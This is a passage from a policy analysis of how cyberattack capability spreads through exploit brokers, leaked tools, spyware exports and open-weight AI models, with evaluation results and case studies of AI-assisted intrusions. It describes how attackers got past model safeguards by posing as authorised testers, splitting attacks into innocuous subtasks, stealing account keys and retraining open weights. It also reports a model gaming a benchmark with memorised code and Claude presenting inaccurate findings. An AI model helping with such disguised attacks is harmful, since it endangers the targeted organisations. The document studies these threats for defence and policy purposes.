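People in the trade told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10–15% to the price. At that rate, an exploit a researcher sold for $1 million would cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three resales. Resellers of finished spyware can add much more. One company charged Poland's anti-corruption bureau nearly $1.5 million on top of the original price of Pegasus. Roberts and colleagues conclude that such markups put the most advanced products out of reach of smaller states and agencies. That is plausible for the newest exploits, but about 100 countries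 have bought something, so price can't have kept many governments out of the market altogether.

A broker can also pass one government's tools to its rivals. Peter Williams, an Australian, was a manager at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight zero-day exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero for trafficking stolen US government*. Trenchant had built the exploits for the US government and a few allies. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorised user, as Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) reports. A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

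Operation Zero paid about $160,000 for each exploit, probably less than an honest seller could have asked, and didn't have to pay for any of the research. A single employee with access was able to get the tools out, which weakens the idea that a careful state can keep its tools to itself.

### Leaked and second-hand tools

The most damaging known leak came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got them. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and let an attacker run code on another machine without a password. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it.

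Four weeks after the leak, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect computers in English hospitals. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. In June, the same exploit was used by NotPetya, the malware behind the second of the 2017 attacks that Chatham House describes. Western governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software and then spread abroad, causing damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, which allowed it to spread to patched machines.

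Russia and North Korea both had experienced cyber forces before the leak. They could build EternalBlue into a larger attack within weeks because they already had the other parts of a cyberattack capability.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which three kinds of user in turn used a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. In February 2025 Google caught a customer of a surveillance company using part of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed the same code on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites. The criminals attacked iPhone users regardless of location and added a program that stole cryptocurrency.

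Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The security company iVerify found similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Similar code doesn't prove where the kit came from, because developers change employers and reuse one another's methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups using a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The suspected Russian group that had used the first kit also used DarkSword.

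In January 2024 Apple fixed the flaw that the first kit used to enter phones running the newest software it could attack. Google first saw the kit more than a year later. Every phone it broke into in 2025 was therefore out of date, and a government that had made its staff install updates would have been safe from it. DarkSword worked on much newer software, so updating gave less protection against it.

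### People who move and states that help

Know-how spreads most directly when experienced people change employers. In the 2010s the United Arab Emirates recruited former American intelligence staff, first through an American contractor and later through an Emirati company. The contractor's work had American export licences, so the US government knowingly allowed part of the transfer. According to the Justice Department, three of the recruits supervised staff at the Emirati company who built systems that could break into phones without any action by the owner. In 2021 the three men agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges.

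By recruiting experienced Americans, the Emirates gained more than a spyware licence would have provided. The recruits brought working methods as well as tools, and people who worked beside them could learn how to choose targets and run an operation. But this approach required money that few smaller countries have and enough experienced Americans willing to move, so buying access is much easier for a poorer government.

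Direct help between governments is the least documented channel. Israel is the clearest example because its defence ministry must approve spyware exports and can grant them as a favour or withhold them. The Atlantic Council attributes Israel's improved relations with some Gulf states partly to exchanges of offensive cyber capability. Allies also carry out attacks together without sharing the tools. A Dutch agent provided help that the United States and Israel needed for the Stuxnet operation, but taking part in that way doesn't teach an ally to build the code.

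### Attempts at restraint

Governments first tried to limit the spread of cyberattack tools through export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own law. In 2013 the members added systems for delivering or commanding "intrusion software" to the lists, along with the technology for developing such software. Security researchers objected that the wording could require a licence for sending a sample of malicious code to a colleague abroad. The members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, and the United States brought its version into force only in 2022.

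The arrangement leaves licensing decisions to the exporting government, so a sale to an abusive police force can be legal. China and Israel aren't members, although Israel follows the control lists. Some vendors also work around the rules. The Israeli vendor Quadream set up its own reseller in 2017 to avoid export controls, according to Roberts and colleagues.

The United States went further and acted against particular companies. In 2021 it put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies may supply to it. It added Intellexa in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on the group and its founder in 2024. NSO ran into serious debt trouble but survived, and American investors took control of it in 2025. Researchers kept finding Intellexa's Predator in use after the sanctions. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list, which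 can't have helped the policy deter other vendors.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and civil society together to address the spread of commercial hacking tools. Its first product for governments was *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which is "voluntary and non-binding". It makes recommendations to states as regulators, customers and users of these tools. Twenty-seven countries have signed it.

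Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, vendors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed the guidelines (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. The digital rights group Access Now had wanted mandatory "kill switches" that would let vendors disable their products (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out the code.

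The process also has a gap in its coverage of governments' own arsenals. It covers more kinds of commercial tool than the American campaign against spyware, but it doesn't explicitly describe capabilities developed for intelligence agencies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). EternalBlue was one of those capabilities. Martin reports that some participants saw Britain and France as trying to restrict other states' access while promoting their own spyware industries. That complaint gives a government that feels threatened a reason to stay out of the process, and states without nuclear weapons have long made a similar one about the nuclear powers.

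### Whether controls only move the vendors

Critics of these measures object, with good evidence, that a vendor under pressure in one country can move to another. In a Lawfare interview, Sherman, Roberts and Graham (2025) discuss "strategic jurisdiction hopping" and the name changes and new corporate structures that accompany it. Bangladesh's purchases show that the buyer's own trade ban can fail in the same way. The number of customer countries has kept rising, or at least hasn't visibly fallen, through more than a decade of export controls and several years of American sanctions.

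But the objection is weaker than it seems. A vendor that sells through three intermediaries has to share its revenue with them or charge more, and Roberts and colleagues report that old versions of its tools may keep circulating after it has lost control of them. Wider circulation makes an exploit easier to detect, which shortens its useful life. A company that moves also still depends on its investors and largest customers. American law applies to the American investors in the Atlantic Council's data wherever the spyware company has its offices, and a government can refuse to buy from any supplier that won't reveal its partners. Roberts and colleagues recommend disclosure rules of this kind for brokers and resellers.

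Publicity can curb spyware suppliers where licensing fails. Quadream reportedly closed in 2023, soon after Microsoft and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published details of its spyware. The closure removed a supplier, but the company's engineers presumably took their skills to other jobs.

Controls seem to have made the best commercial tools more expensive and less reliable without stopping many governments from buying some access. The first half of premise 2 is therefore true of access, but much less true of a lasting ability to attack without a supplier, which still depended on people with scarce skills. Licences, sanctions and codes of conduct work on companies with owners, bank accounts and customers. They would have far less effect on a government that could get those skills from an AI model running on its own computers.

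## How AI models carry the capability to new users

A government that wants an AI model to do the work of scarce specialists has five ways to get one. It can use a company's hosted model as a customer, download an open-weight model, train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, steal a model, or wait for another developer to build an equally good one. These routes differ in who can afford them and who could block them.

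### Hosted models and downloaded ones

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, customers send it requests over the internet. An attacker can open an account and connect the model to software that lets it run commands. Because the company screens requests for signs of hacking, the attacker has to disguise the work, for example as authorised security testing. Almost anyone can try this, since an attempt at a simulated network attack costs tens or hundreds of dollars. An attacker can also use somebody else's account. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists a November 2026 report in which Google described attackers using stolen credentials for AI models.

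Anthropic can stop this kind of misuse while it is happening. It screens requests automatically and can close accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. These controls are imperfect, since China-linked groups still used Claude in 2025.

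The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on computers with enough memory and add software that lets it act as an agent. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the user can retrain it to comply, which researchers have found surprisingly easy.

The model files are free, so the main cost is computing. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight high-end AI chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is about ten times as large. Such servers cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, and an attacker can also rent them by the hour. Nearly any government could afford this, as could a successful ransomware gang.

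Only the developer or its government can block this route, and only before the weights are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed cyber-related material from its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still beat its predecessor. A user with suitable training data could probably restore some of the lost capability.

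In October China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. It isn't clear that such rules would stop a company from publishing a general-purpose model with these skills. Many people would oppose a broad ban on open models, because they cost less, keep data private and prevent a handful of companies from controlling the technology.

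### Copying, stealing and rebuilding a model

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch, but it requires a decent model to start from and people who know how to train it, so it is an option for AI companies and a few governments. The stronger model's owner can make distillation harder by limiting accounts and watching for mass collection of answers.

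Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer has distilled another company's model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

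The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so a copier could collect few answers to them. If that is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of attack skill to copies. But the protection didn't last long. Within weeks of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 made a large advance in exploit development, which Z.ai attributed entirely to further training of the base model it had used for GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Developers can apparently add the skills a copied model lacks by training it further.

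A thief who copies the weights of a leading closed model gets its capability immediately, without the company's screening. The thief would have to break into the developer's network or recruit an employee, copy a very large set of files unnoticed, and then run them on suitable machines. Few besides the strongest intelligence services could expect to succeed, so theft mainly helps states that already have a large cyber force. The capability would spread further if the thief sold or published the files. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Because a theft can't be undone, the developer's security staff and its government's counterintelligence service have to prevent it.

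Independent development costs by far the most, because the largest developers spend billions of dollars on computing. By definition, no smaller country can do it, but a smaller country can receive the result if the new developer sells access or publishes its weights. The best evidence that a second developer can catch up quickly comes from OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. Its GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and matched it on a range of cyber tests. The Decoder reports that by summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. One company's restraint therefore delays the spread only briefly unless its rivals are equally careful. A developer's own government could order such restraint, and countries that control the supply of AI chips can make it harder for foreign developers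 to catch up.

Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 didn't cause a cyber catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to assume that a skilled model will lead to a wave of attacks. However, GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so its launch is a poor guide to what happens when anyone can download an equally skilled model.

### The July 2026 measurement

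For smaller countries, open-weight models are the most important of these routes because they reach the most users and nobody can withdraw them after release. How soon those users gain a given skill depends on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. AISI published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

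One set of tests consisted of 70 tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding vulnerabilities or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person without security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

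The open models did worse on AISI's cyber ranges. In ten runs on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even when it was released. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

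Together, these results gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

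The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a range attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Opus model. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks its set-up probably slightly understates what they can do. A more serious limit is that the estimate compares open models with closed ones from February or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later among the largest advances AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would advance as much.

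### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was the first open-weight candidate to repeat those advances. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported mixed results. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. A model starts by crashing the flawed program and tries to work up to arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever code the attacker chooses.

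Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models' average of 76%. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions carry. Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it finished one of its ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

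The range results are consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months, although this shortfall looks much bigger. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Its distance from the leaders grew because they had advanced so much that spring. Exploit development was the exception, and in July it was reasonable to think that open models might stay weak at it for some time.

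### Open models since August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. In September, researchers at Anthropic reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, much as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and the first open one arrived well before then.

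*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and favours restricting such models. But government testers largely agree. CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it around four months behind the leading American systems.

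Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which it scored out of 16. The model at first averaged only 0.61, far worse than GLM-5.2. The institute found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that govern how the surrounding software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks, and each task cost an estimated $16.57. Less than a month earlier, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit skill had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

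ExploitBench is easier than a real attack in two respects. It tests V8 alone, without the other protections that surround it in a browser. It also uses flaws that are already public, so a model may have seen an analysis or even a working exploit during training. The testing company Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed, but that wouldn't help it find a zero-day, which is already in the original.

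Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. GLM-5.3 was nearly as capable as the best models of the spring, but there were better models by then.

Kimi K3.1 Pro repeated the pattern in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares it with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with basic protections such as live antivirus software. On Doing Life, a small company network, Kimi, an open model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, effectively a tie given so few attempts. Kimi completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed Zero Energy,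 the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If the failed attempts on Doing Life cost about the same, the cost per success was around $140 with failures included. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held at 4 to 7 months.

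### A fixed level of skill and a moving frontier

The lag can shrink while the difference in skill stays the same or grows. Suppose the length of task the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models follow the same path *L* months later. The best models can then complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the best open models can. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, which gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.4 with the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months. The later estimates, a doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of 4 to 7 months, give a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8, so open models were no closer in skill even though they were fewer months behind. The ratios are rough because the lag and the doubling time come from partly different tests.

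"Spread" can therefore refer to the current frontier or to a fixed level of skill. The frontier has hardly spread, since only a few companies have it and they replace it every few months. But a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to take over a network like The Last Ones, starts with one company and becomes available to anyone within months.

| Level of skill | Closed model that had it | Open-weight model that matched it | Months between |
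|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 tasks, at the level of Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 4 |
| Building complete exploits unaided | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| Finishing Doing Life at least once | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | 5 |
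| Finishing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, result published December 2026 | None by early December 2026 | – |

A smaller country's exposure depends mainly on whether the AI models available to attackers are capable enough to breach its networks. For example, in March 2026 no model could have taken over, unaided, a regional hospital's network that was about as weak as The Last Ones and that nobody was monitoring. By April one could, but Anthropic controlled who used it. By the end of July, when Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, any attacker with a foothold in the network and enough computing power had some chance of taking it over. The release of a much better closed model in November makes no difference to this hospital, because attackers already had some chance of success with models that anyone can download.

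Advances in AI models matter more for targets that can resist today's open-weight models. A foreign ministry with such defences is still exposed to states with skilled specialists and to anyone who can use the newest closed models without safeguards. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so the ministry's defences may fail against open-weight models within a year if it doesn't improve them.

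### From a short lag to rapid spread

A short lag alone does not mean that many new groups will soon carry out serious attacks. They would also need computers to run the models, people who know how to use them, and a continuing supply of new open models.

Computing is the weakest of these obstacles. At $140 per success, an attacker could take control of a hundred small, unwatched networks for $14,000, which is less than one technical specialist earns in two months at the salary assumed in the earlier budget. Secrecy raises the price, because an attacker who wants no outside company to see the work must own or rent suitable servers. Even so, the cost is small next to that of a cyber force, and cheaper models such as V4-Pro will keep lowering it. Low reliability isn't much of an obstacle either. An attacker who succeeds once in ten tries, as Kimi K3 did, has about a 90% chance of at least one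 success in 22 similar and independent attempts. That is good enough for a gang that will take any victim, but not for a spy with a single target.

Operator skill is a bigger obstacle. In the Japanese tests, an experienced government team at first got almost nothing out of a model that could write working exploits. An unskilled group might have given up. But the fix was to change three settings, and once someone publishes the right configuration, everyone else can copy it. The need for this kind of skill therefore delays the spread of capability more than it prevents it. However, a configuration file can't supply knowledge of the target or skill at staying hidden.

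The supply of new open models is harder to judge. The most advanced models could get further ahead of open ones if the next advance depends on computing power that only American companies have. That looked possible in April, but open models matched most of the advance in about four or five months. Two or three such cases are too few to establish a rule. A political decision could have a greater effect, because every open-weight model in AISI's comparisons came from China. If Beijing's final export rules covered model weights, or if more companies adopted Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing models that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", the next level of capability might take much longer to spread. However, Moonshot's aim still allows an open model to match skills that closed models already have, which is how each of these levels spread in 2026.

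None of this would reverse the spread that has already happened. Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3, and safeguards in a later version won't affect the copies people already have. Attackers can keep improving an old model by building better software around it or training it further, so the capability available to everyone can rise even if no company publishes another model.

The second half of premise 2 is therefore true of technical skill. A level of skill that one company guards today will probably be widely available within a year, and it can't be taken back. A complete cyber force spreads more slowly, because a downloaded model supplies only part of one.

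## Who has used AI in attacks so far, and who gains most

An experienced intelligence service and a student with a laptop can now use the same AI models, and analysts disagree about which benefits more. Some think AI narrows the gap between strong and weak attackers by giving the weak ones skills they could never have recruited. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, divides attackers into leading cyber powers, advanced criminals and everyone else. He expects the last group to benefit most, since the other two already succeed so often that AI mainly lowers their costs. Others think AI widens the gap, because a service that already has analysts, covert servers and a list of targets can do more with any model than a newcomer can.

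If AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers, a smaller country would face more of them, including gangs and neighbours that couldn't attack it before. The same few powers would steal more from it if AI widens the gap.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

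The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Software they had built split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves and gave them to many copies of the model. Claude explored networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to start an actual attack, when to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to keep. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

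Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. If people did the rest, every 5 to 10 hours' worth of tactical work took one hour of human effort. The estimate is rough because the company inferred it from the volume and pattern of requests, and it leaves out the effort of building the software and using the stolen intelligence.

Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company closed accounts and warned victims.

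The campaign partly supports each side of the dispute. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that anyone can download. But the group was skilled enough to build its own coordinating software, and evidence suggests that it handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) conclude that the case doesn't show that attack capability has been fully democratised, because the attacker was already highly capable. They add that states with few experts may increasingly be able to combine a handful of operators with powerful AI agents.

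### Russia, Iran and North Korea

APT28, the Russian group also called Fancy Bear, used AI much more modestly in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program APT28 used against Ukraine. While posing as an image generator, the program prompted an open-weight model, hosted by the American company Hugging Face, to write commands for collecting documents and details of the computer. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

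PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. The model did only a small part of the work, writing commands that a competent programmer could have written in minutes. Keeping those commands out of the program may have made it harder for security software to recognise. But PROMPTSTEAL depended on an outside service, probably accessed with stolen account tokens, and stopped being useful if it lost that connection.

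Another Russian espionage group had gone much further by 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude at every stage. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote any that was detected until it passed. This makes the weak evasion scores in Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra less reassuring. A model that often fails to avoid detection can still be useful if the attacker first has it test and revise malware against copies of the security software. However, this testing can't prepare malware for a human analyst who notices something odd.

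In the Iranian and North Korean cases in Google's 2025 account, AI mostly saved labour. The Iranian group MuddyWater posed as a student to get help from Google's Gemini model with custom malware. It gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the campaign. A second Iranian group, APT42, used Gemini to write and translate deceptive messages. It also tried to build a tool that would use personal data to answer plain-language questions, such as who owned a phone number or where a person had travelled.

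North Korean hackers used Gemini to research cryptocurrency wallets and write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. One group also used faked images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency business to get victims to install malware. Another researched vulnerabilities, probably to prepare attacks on browsers and network devices. A year later, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

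The cyber forces of all four countries were experienced long before they had language models. These cases show that AI lets established attackers do more, but they can't show whether it creates new attackers.

### Criminals, students and volunteers

The best evidence that AI helps weaker attackers catch up comes from people without state backing. In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks without paying for it, because the whole campaign ran on stolen access keys. Anthropic found that the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for finding people connected to a political movement. The activist also developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. That fits poorly with Anthropic's remark that none of the operations it studied relied on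 an entirely novel technique, although the other methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group worked on a larger scale. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

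Anthropic also traced a campaign to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. Their AI agents searched for vulnerabilities around the clock and in one month found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices. The operators scouted foreign governments but concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. One of them had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another.

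Attackers can do similar things with open-weight models. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who ran a DeepSeek model inside Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and gave it orders over Telegram. The agent scanned more than 460 targets, and the attacker breached at least three organisations. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered that the agent had then started a file server that exposed the attacker's tools and session logs to the internet.

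Criminals are also getting help from AI with zero-days. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced the first attacker it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented the attack.

Volunteers could become another large group of users. The IT Army of Ukraine attracted about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026). Its administrators post targets and tools, and volunteers flood the targets' websites with traffic. But the scenarios in which such volunteers deploy AI agents are hypothetical, so the French-speaking activist is so far better evidence of what a political amateur can do.

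### Attacks on the governments of smaller countries

The largest documented case was in Mexico. According to Live Science, a small group breached nine federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that investigated, counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. An earlier account, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), described a single unknown user who asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker and find ways to automate the theft.

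Another attacker soon followed the first one's example, and CloudSEK, a security company based in Singapore, found the imitator's server.

The hacking group Silent Lynx had access to the computer network of Tajikistan's national railway from at least mid-August to early October 2026. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group used the Hermes framework, mainly with DeepSeek models, to scout networks, collect data and erase traces. It used one railway employee's password to enter the system that Tajik ministries use to exchange official letters. It took thousands of documents that the defence ministry had received or processed that year. It also compromised a server belonging to an Uzbek forestry programme.

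The Russian espionage group that used Claude also broke into a North African government's technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies. In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko warned Thailand about an operation against its finance ministry, in which attackers had left an AI agent to work alone. They describe it in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026).

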